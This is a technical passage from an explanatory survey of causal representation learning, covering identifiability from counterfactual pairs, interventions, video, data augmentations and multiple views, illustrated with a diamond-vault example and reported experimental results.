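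The experiments measured how closely each learned variable correlated with its true counterpart. On artificial data where each change affected a single coordinate, the average correlation was 0.99 for up to 20 factors when every example came with all the changes. With only one change per example, it fell to between 0.82 and 0.88 at 20 factors. On pictures of two to four balls, moving one coordinate at a time gave at least 0.97. Moving two at a time gave between 0.71 and 0.87, and using every possible pair raised this to between 0.86 and 0.93.

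These pictures can also violate the assumption, made by all the theorems, that the mixing function is invertible. If two balls look alike, swapping them changes the factors but not the picture. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, found that recovery fails in practice with several objects. They solved this with a network that represents each object separately, which also needed far fewer changes to the factors.

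### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers use other methods in place of pairs. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare whole classes of images, such as sharks and turtles, without matching individual cases. Under a sparsity requirement, concepts found in only one of two classes can be separated from those of the other, even if the data are not varied enough to recover everything else. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) also uses sparsity, this time in how the factors affect the data, to obtain guarantees for intersections and differences of sets of factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that the factors have orthogonal effects on the data.

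Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, keep the pairs but no longer rebuild the images. Their network predicts the representation of one observation from that of another. If the factors follow a stationary Gaussian process over time, this prediction alone recovers them up to a rotation, the same ambiguity that two Gaussian variables had in passive samples. Matched pairs then remove the part of the rotation that matters. Let $z_H$ be the block that each pair shares and $z_L$ the block that may change, both of known size. After the rotation, the learned shared block is

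$$r_H = A_{11} z_H + A_{12} z_L .$$

Within a pair, $r_H$ changes by $A_{12}\,\Delta z_L$. If it never changes, and the changes in $z_L$ across all pairs cover every direction, then $A_{12}$ must be zero. If $A$ is a rotation, the learned changing block then cannot depend on $z_H$ either. Shared pairs alone would give only the first result, consistency. The second, restrictiveness, follows from allowing only rotations.

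The requirement that the changes cover every direction can fail without obvious signs. If the viewpoint and the lighting always change in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the network can't separate that combination from the shared content.

Hua and colleagues also bound the error when the learned blocks match only approximately. If the mean squared difference in $r_H$ within pairs is at most $\varepsilon$, and the mean squared change in $z_L$ is at least $\mu$ in every direction, then

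$$\|A_{12}\|_F \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu},$$

where the left side measures the total leakage from $z_L$ into the shared block. With one variable in each block, the leakage can never exceed 1. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ limits it to 0.1 if $\mu = 1$. If the pairs barely vary, with $\mu = 0.01$, the limit is 1, and the bound rules out nothing.

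## Can pairs recover hidden variables that cause one another?

In a working vault the diamond's position affects the picture, so an intervention on one variable can change two. Here are the three versions of the night from before, with a new column for the picture's error, $E - W$:

| | $W$ | $E$ | $E - W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night as it was | 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| The same night with old footage | 2 | 0 | −2 |
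| The same night with the diamond moved | 7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |

Moving the diamond changes both $W$ and $E$. But a researcher who describes the vault by $W$ and $E - W$ finds exactly one change in each pair. The two are also independent on undisturbed nights, when $E - W$ is the vibration $N_E$. A method that looks for independent factors and one change per pair, like that of Locatello and colleagues, would therefore tend to learn the picture's error, $E - W$, instead of the picture, $E$.

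Brehmer and colleagues proved that pairs can nevertheless recover $W$ and $E$ themselves, along with the *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The proof relies on perfect interventions. Old footage does not depend on tonight's diamond, so the new value of $E$ is independent of $W$. The new value of the picture's error, $E - W$, still depends on $W$, so the error cannot be the variable that the intervention set.

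### The theorem

Let $s$ be the *solution function*, which works through the structural equations in order and turns the noise terms $\varepsilon$ into the latent variables $z$. For the vault, $s(N_W, N_E) = (N_W,\; N_W + N_E)$. Nature generates a pair as follows:

$$\varepsilon \sim p, \qquad z = s(\varepsilon), \qquad x = g(z),$$

$$I \sim p_I, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i \sim \tilde p_i \ \text{ for } i \in I, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon_j = \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for } j \notin I, \qquad \tilde z = \tilde s_I(\tilde\varepsilon), \qquad \tilde x = g(\tilde z).$$

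Here $I$ is the set of variables that the intervention targets, and $\tilde s_I$ is the solution function of the changed equations. The researcher sees $x$ and $\tilde x$, and nobody tells her $I$. The theorem assumes that:

1. there are $n$ latent variables, each a single real number with its own noise term, and the researcher knows $n$;
2. the noise terms are independent and can take any real value, and no variable affects itself through a loop;
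3. once the causes of a variable have fixed values, the variable is a smooth and invertible function of its noise term;
4. the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
5. every intervention is perfect and atomic, and gives its target a random new value;
6. every variable is the target in some pairs, and in some pairs nothing changes;
7. the model is *faithful*, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

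Two models that meet these conditions produce the same distribution of pairs exactly when they are equivalent. Recovery is then elementwise, with each learned variable a smooth, invertible function of one true variable, and the graphs, structural equations and intervention frequencies also correspond.

Brehmer and colleagues point out that one can rewrite nearly any structural causal model to satisfy the third condition without changing what happens on undisturbed nights or under interventions. But the rewriting can change the pairs, so the condition is more than a technicality. Suppose the vault has two cameras, each with its own vibration, and the second takes over when the diamond is more than 5 centimetres to the right. If both cameras vibrate in the same way on average, a model with a single vibration gives the right statistics for any batch of nights. It gets the pairs wrong, because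 when the diamond moves from 2 to 7 centimetres, the second camera takes over and the vibration changes as well.

### The proof

Suppose a second model fits the pairs as well as the true one. As before, the map $\varphi = g'^{-1} \circ g$ converts the true latent values into the second model's. The proof has to show that $\varphi$ only reorders the variables and rescales each one separately.

**Pairs separate by target.** The vault has two variables, each with a value before and after the intervention, so each pair is a point in a four-dimensional space. All pairs with looped footage satisfy $\tilde W = W$. All pairs with a moved diamond satisfy $\tilde E - \tilde W = E - W$, because the vibration is the same in both records. Each equation defines a three-dimensional sheet, and the two sheets meet only where neither variable changed. A random new value almost never equals the old one, so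 almost every pair with an intervention lies on exactly one sheet.

The second model also has sheets, and $\varphi$ must map each true sheet onto one of these learned sheets. It can't split a true sheet between two learned sheets, because learned sheets cross at an angle and a smooth map can't crease a smooth sheet. So the second model groups the pairs by target as the true model does, although it may label the targets differently.

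**A perfect intervention erases the past.** Consider the pairs with looped footage. The second model treats all of them as perfect interventions on one of its own variables, $V$. The new value $\tilde V$ must then be independent of everything in the first record, including $W$. But $\tilde V$ is also a function of the true variables after the intervention, which are $\tilde E$ and the unchanged $W$:

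$$\tilde V = F(\tilde E, W).$$

The position in the old footage, $\tilde E$, is also independent of $W$. So $F$ must turn $\tilde E$ into a random number whose distribution is the same for every $W$. The blend $F = \tilde E + W$ fails because its distribution shifts with $W$.

**For single numbers, $F$ ignores $W$, but this does not follow from independence alone.** Suppose $\tilde E$ is a standard Gaussian, and let $F$ equal $\tilde E$ when the diamond is to the right of centre and $-\tilde E$ when it is to the left. The Gaussian is symmetric, so the output of $F$ has the same distribution wherever the diamond is. The output is therefore independent of $W$, even though $F$ uses $W$ to choose the sign.

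Smoothness excludes this case, since the sign jumps when the diamond crosses the centre. To see that it excludes every other case as well, convert $\tilde E$ and $\tilde V$ to percentile ranks $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1. For each fixed $W$, $F$ becomes a smooth map from $u$ to $v$ that keeps a uniform distribution uniform. Only two maps do this:

$$v = u \qquad \text{and} \qquad v = 1 - u .$$

If the slope were zero at some point, the map would squeeze a small interval around it into a much shorter one, and too much probability would pile up there. The slope is therefore positive everywhere or negative everywhere. If it is positive, the map sends the interval from 0 to $u$ onto the interval from 0 to $v$. The two must have the same length, so $v = u$. A negative slope gives $v = 1 - u$ in the same way. A tent-shaped map, which rises with slope 2 to the middle and then falls with slope −2,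 also keeps the distribution uniform, but it has a corner at the top. (Brehmer and colleagues took this argument from a user of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.)

$F$ cannot jump between the two maps as $W$ varies smoothly, so it is the same map for every $W$. $V$ therefore depends on $E$ alone. The same argument, applied to the pairs with a moved diamond, shows that the other learned variable depends on $W$ alone.

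Once the variables are learned, the researcher can work out the causal graph. The learned variables are rescaled copies of the true ones, so they change in the same pairs, and those changes show which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. For example, moving the diamond changes the picture, but replacing the picture never changes the diamond.

This step requires faithfulness. Suppose the vault also has an alarm that compares the picture with a weight sensor, $A := E - W + N_A$. The diamond's position enters this equation through $E$ and $W$, but when the diamond moves, their changes cancel and $A$ stays the same. Faithfulness excludes such cancellations. Without it, the proof would still show that the learned variables match the true ones, but it would no longer determine the graph.

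Telling direct causes from indirect ones takes one more step. If a guard writes down what he sees on the screen, the diamond affects his log only through the picture. Brehmer and colleagues apply the lemma about percentile ranks again, to the noise terms, and find that these also match one by one. The learned equations are then rescaled copies of the true ones, so the equation for the log includes the picture but not the diamond.

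### Imperfect interventions

Brehmer and colleagues give a counterexample for imperfect interventions. In terms of the vault, suppose that nobody ever loops the footage and that people only tilt the camera, so that the equation for the picture becomes $E := W + 3 + \tilde N_E$. A rival model keeps $W$ but replaces $E$ with the sum $S = W + E$. Its equations are

$$S := 2W + N_E \quad \text{normally}, \qquad S := 2W + 3 + \tilde N_E \quad \text{with a tilted camera}.$$

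On the night in the table, $S$ is 4.1. If someone tilts the camera and the new vibration is 0.2, $E$ rises to 5.2 and $S$ to 7.2. If someone moves the diamond to 7 instead, $E$ rises to 7.1 and $S$ to 14.1. In either model, tilting the camera changes one variable and moving the diamond changes two. Both models produce the same pairs, so the researcher cannot learn from any amount of data whether her second variable is the picture or a blend of the picture and the diamond.

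Looped footage would expose the blend, but only to a researcher who knows that the intervention was perfect. After the loop, $S$ equals $W + \tilde N_E$, which still depends on the diamond. If she has to allow for imperfect interventions, she can't reject a model in which the loop was imperfect.

In this counterexample the variable for the diamond survives intact. It need not. The vault with the tilting camera also fits a model whose two variables are the picture's error, $D = E - W$, and the picture itself:

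$$D := M_1, \qquad E := D + M_2 .$$

$M_1$ is the old vibration $N_E$, and $M_2$ is the old $N_W$. Tilting the camera gives the error $D$ a new value, which changes the picture $E$. Moving the diamond gives $M_2$ a new value, which changes $E$ but not $D$, so in this model it is an imperfect intervention on the picture. The arrow runs from the error to the picture. The diamond's position is now a noise term, not one of these two variables, so a researcher who looked for it only among the learned variables would not find it.

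Brehmer and colleagues consider perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes, arguably the least realistic assumption for many systems. People who intervene in a real system usually only nudge a variable.

### Angles and positions

The proof relies on an interval having only two smooth maps that keep a uniform distribution uniform. A circle has infinitely many, since rotating it by any angle also keeps the distribution uniform. Brehmer and colleagues use this to construct their other counterexample.

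The diamond sits on a turntable at angle $W$ and appears in the picture at angle $E$. $W$ is equally likely to be any angle, and $E := W + N_E$, where $N_E$ is usually close to zero and sums wrap around at 360 degrees. Someone sometimes turns the table to a random angle, and sometimes loops old footage that shows the diamond at a random angle. The rival model has two variables, $W$ and the error $D = E - W$, with no arrow between them.

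| | $W$ | $E$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The night as it was | 90° | 100° | 10° |
| The same night with old footage | 90° | 30° | 300° |
| The same night with the table turned | 200° | 210° | 10° |

Turning the table changes only $W$ in the rival model, and looping the footage changes only $D$. The footage shows every angle with equal probability. Subtracting $W$ only rotates these angles, so the new $D$ is also equally likely to be any angle, whatever $W$ is. Looping the footage therefore counts as a perfect intervention on $D$ in the rival model too. The rival produces exactly the same pairs as the true model and meets every condition of the theorem except that its variables are angles. Yet the diamond affects the picture in the true model, while neither variable affects the other in the rival.

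On a straight line the same rival fails, because after the loop the values of $E - W$ centre on a point that moves with the diamond. On the circle, the ambiguity would remain even if some angles were more common in the footage, because one can stretch the circle until all angles are equally likely, turn it, and undo the stretching.

Variables with more than one dimension have the same weakness. Suppose the picture shows the diamond's position on a flat surface, so $E$ has two coordinates, while $W$ is still one number. The positions in the old footage follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the middle of the surface. We can define a learned variable by rotating $E$ about the middle by an angle proportional to $W$, say 10 degrees per centimetre. The Gaussian looks the same after any rotation, so after a loop the learned variable has the same distribution for every $W$. It therefore passes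 as the target of a perfect intervention, even though it mixes the picture with the diamond. Shu and colleagues used the same trick for the angle and the disc.

A distribution without rotational symmetry would not help. In two or more dimensions, every smooth distribution has a continuous range of transformations that leave it unchanged, much as stirring a cup of water leaves its density the same everywhere. The choice of transformation can depend smoothly on $W$. Distributions on a line have no such continuous range.

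The researcher could treat the picture's two coordinates as separate variables, each a single number. The theorem then requires some pairs in which someone changed only the horizontal coordinate and others in which someone changed only the vertical one, but a loop of old footage normally changes both.

### From the theorem to a network

The theorem applies to models that reproduce the distribution of pairs exactly, but it doesn't show how to find one. Brehmer and colleagues first tried the obvious design, which they call an *explicit latent causal model*. It is a variational autoencoder whose latent variables are the causal variables, and it learns the graph at the same time. Training was difficult because the variables and the graph are each hard to learn without the other. On four of six sets of rendered images, the median of three training runs found the right graph. On the other two,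 the disentanglement score was 0.45 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect. On almost every set, one random seed succeeded and another failed. In a common failure, the model reversed an arrow in the graph and then got stuck, because any small change to the variables made the fit worse.

The second design, the *implicit latent causal model*, avoids choosing a graph. Its latent variables are *noise encodings*. A record's noise encoding is the set of noise terms that would have produced that record in an undisturbed vault, so for the record before the intervention, it is the actual noise terms. On the night in the table, the encoding before the loop is $(2,\, 0.1)$. After the loop, the picture shows 0 while the diamond is at 2. With a live camera, that picture would require a vibration of −2, so the encoding is $(2,\, {-2})$.

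Noise encodings are convenient because only the component that belongs to the intervention's target changes. The network processes a pair in five steps:

1. Encode both records as noise encodings.
2. Guess the target, giving a higher probability to components that changed more.
3. For all other components, replace the two values with a common one that lies between them.
4. Rebuild both records from the result.
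5. Convert the target's new noise encoding into a causal variable, using a learned function that may depend on the other noise terms.

The first four steps resemble the adaptive algorithm of Locatello and colleagues. On their own they would yield the picture's error instead of the picture, and the fifth step corrects this. Training favours a function whose output follows the same Gaussian distribution whatever the other noise terms are, as a perfect intervention requires. In the vault, the encoding −2 depends on where the diamond was. Adding the diamond's position $W$ gives $-2 + 2 = 0$, the position in the old footage, which doesn't depend on where the diamond was. The learned function adds $W$, and so represents the diamond's effect on the picture.

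The team trained the network in stages, turning on the functions of the fifth step only after the encoder had learned something useful. This improved the results substantially. After training, they extracted the graph in two ways. They ran ENCO, an existing causal discovery method, on the learned variables, and they checked which noise terms each learned function actually uses.

### Results

Brehmer and colleagues tested the implicit model on three kinds of data. The simplest consists of points in the plane, generated by passing two variables, one of which causes the other, through a nonlinear mixing function. The second consists of images of rendered objects, such as a teapot, with three variables: the object's colour, the spotlight's colour and the spotlight's position. It has six versions, each with a different causal graph and object. The third, CausalCircuit, shows a simulated robot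 arm above three buttons with lights. Pressing a button brightens its light, and the green and blue lights also brighten the red one.

The main comparison was with a network that uses the same pairs but assumes that the variables don't affect one another. The table gives the disentanglement scores:

| Data | Implicit model | Same pairs, no causal effects | Ordinary autoencoder, no use of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
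| Points in the plane | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rendered objects | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On two of the three kinds of data, the acausal network scored below an autoencoder that did not use the pairing. On the rendered objects, the acausal network scored 1.00 when the three variables were independent and 0.60 when arrows in the graph connected all of them, while the implicit model never scored below 0.99.

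The acausal network nevertheless identified the target of the intervention as often as the implicit model did, in 96 to 100 percent of pairs. This would be expected if it had learned something like the noise terms, which show clearly which variable was changed but are not the variables themselves. High accuracy at identifying interventions is therefore poor evidence that a network has found the right variables.

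With ENCO, the implicit model gave the correct graph on all eight datasets. The check on the learned functions got one arrow wrong on one dataset. For the robot arm, whose true graph has five arrows, the graph from the acausal network had five errors.

These results are strong, but the data suited the method. All the data came from simulators that could replay a scene with the same noise, and the interventions were perfect by design. Colour and spotlight position are angles, and the team confined them to part of the circle, which avoids the problem with the turntable. For the robot arm, the team first compressed each image to 16 numbers with a separate autoencoder.

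The method worked reliably with the lights only when their brightness was continuous. When each light could only be on or off, the model had difficulty separating them. The theorem does not cover that case, and its proof suggests why. A learned variable that reverses its meaning depending on another light would have to jump. Smoothness rules out such a jump for continuous variables, but not for on/off variables, which can only change by jumping.

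Brehmer and colleagues also tested how the number of variables affects recovery, using random graphs with 2 to 20 variables, linear effects and a simple rotation as the mixing function. The implicit model reliably separated up to about 10 variables. With more, it recovered both the variables and the graphs less accurately, even though a rotation is much easier to undo than the rendering of an image. The team describes the setting as far from practical for now.

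### Video as a substitute for pairs

Two consecutive frames of a video are at best an approximate counterfactual pair, because the camera vibrates and other objects move between frames. Brehmer and colleagues left open whether the approximation is good enough. Other work doesn't require the noise to stay fixed, but requires different information instead.

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, assume that the researcher knows which variables someone intervened on between two frames, though not the new values. Their network divides its learned variables into blocks, one for each causal variable and one for everything left over. Let $z^t$ be the learned variables at time $t$, $z_i^{t+1}$ the block for causal variable $i$ in the next frame, and $I_i^{t+1}$ a label that is 1 if someone intervened on that variable. The model of how the scene develops is

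$$p(z^{t+1} \mid z^t, I^{t+1}) = \prod_{i=0}^{K} p(z_i^{t+1} \mid z^t, I_i^{t+1}),$$

where $K$ is the number of causal variables, and the leftover block, $i = 0$, has no intervention label. Each block may depend on the whole previous frame but on only one label, so it has to collect the information that responds to that label.

The theorem requires the labels, but it allows imperfect interventions, fresh noise in every frame and variables with several dimensions. It also requires that no label is completely determined by another. If people only intervene on two variables together, or never intervene on either, then in some systems no method can separate the two.

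The network recovers only the part of each variable that the interventions affect, which Lippe and colleagues call the *minimal causal variable*. In their example, a ball rolls around inside one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. The learned variable records which box the ball is in. The ball's position within the box goes to the leftover block, because no intervention changes it and nothing in the data shows which causal variable it belongs to.

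On rendered videos of a teapot, the two versions of CITRIS explained 96 and 98 percent of the variance in the true variables. A method that assumes the variables are independent explained 65 percent. Another method, which used the same labels as CITRIS but a less restrictive model, explained 78 percent in the better of its two versions. But when Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, applied CITRIS to an optical experiment whose inputs they controlled, CITRIS failed to recover those inputs from either the real measurements or simplified simulated ones.

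CITRIS also assumes that causes act only from one frame to the next. The vault breaks this assumption, because a live picture shows the diamond's position in the same frame. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a frame by letting each learned variable also depend on its causes in that frame. But the survey also describes the interventions as cutting a variable off from its causes, which makes them perfect. So for a vault with a live picture, the video method still assumes perfect interventions, the assumption that causes the most trouble with pairs.

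Requiring labels is also demanding, since somebody has to know what each action affected. *BISCUIT*, by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, replaces the labels with a record of the action itself, such as the movement of a robot arm. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables an action affects, and assumes only that each variable has two modes of behaviour, one when the robot interacts with it and one when it doesn't.

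This is enough to rule out the rotated Gaussian variables that passive samples could not. Suppose two variables have Gaussian noise, and an interaction raises the mean of the affected variable from 0 to 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first new variable has a mean of 0 without any interaction, 1.41 if the robot interacts with one variable, and 2.83 if it interacts with both. A variable with two modes can have only two means, so the researcher can reject the rotated model.

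The full theorem requires that no variable's pattern of interactions determines another's, and that the effects of the interactions vary enough, for example with the previous state of the scene. When the pattern of interactions does not depend on that state, about $\log_2 K + 2$ different actions can be enough for $K$ variables, which is 6 actions for 16 variables. Like CITRIS, the method assumes that variables do not affect one another within a frame.

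### Relaxing the other assumptions

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) drops the assumption that records are matched in pairs, but still assumes perfect interventions on single variables. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, assume paired records and perfect interventions, but an intervention may target several variables at once, and some variables may never be targeted. The researcher also no longer needs to know the number of variables. With these weaker assumptions, she in general recovers a coarser causal graph, in which each node can stand for a group of variables.

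## What can be recovered when only some of the variables are ever changed?

Brehmer and colleagues' theorem requires each latent variable to be intervened on in at least some of the pairs. Many sources of pairs don't allow this. In *self-supervised learning*, which trains networks without labels, a researcher often edits one photograph in two random ways, for instance by cropping it and distorting its colours, and trains a network to give both versions similar outputs. Such edits change the colours and framing but not, for example, which animal the photograph shows. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved theorems that guarantee block recovery of everything the edits leave unchanged, but guarantee nothing about the rest.

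### Content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the variables that never change within a pair *content*, $c$, and the variables that may change *style*, $s$. The first observation is $x = g(c, s)$. A random subset of the style variables then takes new values, and the second observation is $\tilde x = g(c, \tilde s)$.

Content may cause style, and the variables inside each block may depend on one another in any way. Style cannot cause content, because a change in style would then change the content as well. Each pair is a counterfactual pair for an intervention on style, and the intervention may be imperfect. The theorems assume that:

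1. the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
2. the latent variables have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere on a connected region;
3. every style variable belongs to some set that changes with positive probability, and the new values of that set have a smooth density that is positive everywhere close to the old values;
4. the researcher knows how many content variables there are.

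Knowing that a block of variables never changes takes the place of perfect interventions. If people only tilted the vault's camera, for example, the diamond's position would be the unchanging block, or "content". The researcher could then reject the rival model whose two variables were the picture's error and the picture, because both change.

The third assumption allows style variables to change together and by small amounts, but the changes must be able to go in every direction. If an editing program always raised brightness and contrast by the same amount, their difference would stay fixed in every pair and would count as content. Small changes are also enough only if the region is connected. Suppose all the photographs show either full daylight or deep night, and the program adjusts the brightness slightly. The two versions of a photograph would then always show both day or both night,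 so "day or night" would also count as content.

### Why the shared output cannot depend on style

Let $h_c(c, s)$ be the part of the network's output that has to match within pairs, written as a function of the true latent variables. After perfect training,

$$h_c(c, s) = h_c(c, \tilde s)$$

for almost every pair. Suppose that $h_c$ nevertheless depended on some style variable, say brightness. At some point, its slope with respect to brightness would then differ from zero. Because $h_c$ is smooth, the slope would keep its sign nearby, so two slightly different brightnesses would give different outputs. The outputs would still differ if the content and the other style variables were shifted a little. There would thus be a whole region of possible pairs with unequal outputs, and by the third assumption, pairs fall into that region with positive probability. This contradicts the equation, so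 $h_c$ depends on content alone.

The argument doesn't show that $h_c$ contains all the content. Take one content variable, an object's horizontal position $c$ between −1 and 1, and one style variable, its brightness $s$ between 0 and 1. In one pair, the object stays at −0.5 while its brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Here are five possible outputs:

| Output | First image | Second image | Equal in all pairs? | Determines the position? |
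|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | no | no |
| $c + s$ | −0.3 | 0.3 | no | no |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| $c^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes | no |
| $3c$ | −1.5 | −1.5 | yes | yes |

Requiring equal outputs excludes $s$ and $c + s$, but it still allows a network to output zero for every input, or to output $c^2$, which does not distinguish left from right. A second requirement has to exclude these two cases.

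One option is to make the whole encoder invertible. It then produces two numbers, of which only the first has to match within pairs. The first number cannot be $c^2$, because the slope of $c^2$ is zero at the centre. The second number alone would have to reflect small changes in both position and brightness there, which is impossible for a smooth encoder with a smooth inverse. The matching requirement is still needed, because the encoder $(c + s,\; s)$ is invertible but its first number mixes position with brightness.

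Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved two theorems of this kind. The first covers fitting a generative model with a fixed content block to the distribution of pairs, then inverting its mixing function. The second covers training an invertible encoder directly, minimizing only the squared difference between its content outputs for the two observations in a pair. Neither method is practical for large images, because generative models of images are hard to fit and invertible networks allow only certain designs.

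Their third theorem lets the encoder $f$ be any smooth function with as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. It minimizes

$$\mathbb E\,\big\| f(x) - f(\tilde x) \big\|^2 - H\big(f(x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs spread over the available space. A network that always outputs zero has the lowest possible entropy. The highest possible value, 0, belongs to the uniform distribution.

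The proof shows that an encoder can reach both optima at once by applying Darmois's construction to the content variables, which gives uniform outputs that depend only on content. This construction also shows that recovery from passive samples is impossible. Any other optimal encoder must also depend only on content and have uniform outputs. It must therefore be an invertible function of content, since a smooth map that merged different contents would concentrate probability somewhere, making its outputs non-uniform.

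This objective is close to one in common use. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs $r_i$ and $r_i'$ for two versions of picture $i$, and different outputs for different pictures, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j')/\tau\big)},$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator favours equal outputs within a pair. The denominator pushes different pictures apart, and with very many pictures it acts as an estimate of the entropy. The theorem therefore offers an explanation of why contrastive learning works, but only for unlimited data and perfect optimization.

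### What happens to the style variables

The pairs do not determine style. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* gives a counterexample in which an encoder with outputs $c$ and $s - c$ meets both requirements, but its second output mixes style with content, as the picture's error did in the vault example.

The paper's claim that a lossless encoder recovers style whenever the two blocks are independent is too strong. Such an encoder can fail to recover style even if $c$ and $s$ are independent, so the researcher must also require the learned blocks to be independent. That is enough for a single style variable, by the percentile-rank argument in Brehmer and colleagues' proof, but not for two or more, as Shu and colleagues' example of the angle and the disc shows.

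*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) relies on other assumptions. It proves that a researcher with data from several domains can recover style up to an invertible map if differential independence holds and the mixing function makes every small change in style alter the data.

### Tests with known variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first generated data from five content and five style variables. They trained an encoder by contrastive learning and then tried to predict the true variables from its output. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

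| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among the variables | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | none | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | within each block, and content causes style | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content in all four cases. Content that causes style also predicts it, so the score of 0.80 for style doesn't prove that the encoder mixed the two. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* checks for such mixing on similar data by comparing how well the learned block and the true content predict style. The true content alone predicted the four style variables with $R^2$ between 0.32 and 0.71, and the learned block predicted them about equally well, so it had probably not picked up anything beyond the content.

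The score of 0.37 has a different cause. When the content variables depend on one another, fewer numbers can describe them, and the encoder used its spare outputs for style. An encoder also includes style whenever it has too many outputs, because doing so raises the entropy. If it has too few, it learns a mixture of the content variables. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) deals with unknown block sizes, but for data without matched pairs.

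### Tests on images

For a harder test, the team built Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. Ten other variables describe the object's position, rotation and hue, the spotlight's position and hue, and the background's hue. Some variables depend on others. For example, the hare's hue tends to match its surroundings, like camouflage.

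The team made pairs in two ways. In some, they rendered the scene again with new values for chosen variables, as the theorem assumes. In others, they edited the finished image, as people do in practice. The encoder always had eight outputs. The table shows how well they predicted the object's class and five other properties:

| What differs within a pair | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
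|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rendering: all hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| New rendering: all positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Edit: distorted colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Edit: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Edit: small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With new renderings, the encoder reliably discarded what had changed. The scores for background hue and spotlight position, which don't depend on the object, fell to 0.00 when they varied. The score for the object's hue stayed at 0.30, but the object's class partly predicts its hue.

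The guarantee that all content is kept held up less well in these experiments than the guarantee that style is excluded. When only the hues change within a pair, the class, the positions and the rotation stay fixed. Together these are eight variables, as many as the encoder has outputs. But the rotation scored only 0.30, hardly more than the 0.28 it scored when it varied within the pairs. The object's position along one axis scored 0.15, which von Kügelgen and colleagues describe as inexplicable. An earlier layer of the same network, with 100 outputs, scored 0.88 for that position and about 0.7 for the rotation, so the network lost this information after that layer.

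Recovery was harder with edited images. With small crops alone, the class score was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven classes. Both crops show the same background colour, and the encoder recorded almost nothing else. Distorting the colours as well removed this shortcut and raised the class score to 1.00. SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, uses the same combination on photographs.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out two ways edits break the theorem's assumptions. Edits often change several variables in a correlated way, so the changes don't go in every direction. They can also create images that no setting of the original variables would produce, such as combinations of colours that a single hue can't describe. Such images have additional variables, and if one of these is the same in both versions, the encoder may record it in place of the class. The assumption that content is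 exactly equal within each pair may also be too strict. *InfoNCE* (2024) describes a looser division, in which content varies too, but much less than style.

The choice of edits therefore determines what counts as content, even if the researcher cares about something else. If a disease shows in the colour of the tissue, a network trained on pairs with distorted colours will learn to discard the colour. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge caution in medical imaging for this reason.

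### Several views at once

A pair need not consist of a situation before and after a change. A patient may have an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test on the same day, and each depends on some aspects of her health and not on others. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* extends the content theorem to any number of such views. View $k$ depends on a set $S_k$ of the latent variables, through its own mixing function, so one view can be a picture and another a text. Each view has to determine the variables it depends on, but none has to determine all of them. The content of a collection $V$ of views is what they have in common:

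$$C = \bigcap_{k \in V} S_k .$$

The researcher trains one encoder per view, again requiring the outputs to be equal across views and to have maximum entropy. With unlimited data, every encoder recovers the variables in $C$ as a block, even if the latent variables cause one another.

The paper's main example has six latent variables and four views. View 1 depends on all of the variables except 6, view 2 on all except 4, view 3 on all except 5, and view 4 on all except 3. Views 1 and 2 together recover the block $\{1, 2, 3, 5\}$. Adding view 3 reduces it to $\{1, 2, 3\}$, and adding view 4 reduces it to $\{1, 2\}$. More views mean a smaller shared block, which helps isolate variables, but no selection of these views can separate variable 1 from variable 2, because every view depends on both.

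Training separate encoders for every collection of views would take a lot of computation, so a second theorem uses one encoder per view and a set of switches that select the outputs each collection shares. The block sizes don't have to be known in advance, because the method looks for the solution that shares as many outputs as possible. That search is difficult in practice, and the paper suggests trying different block sizes instead.

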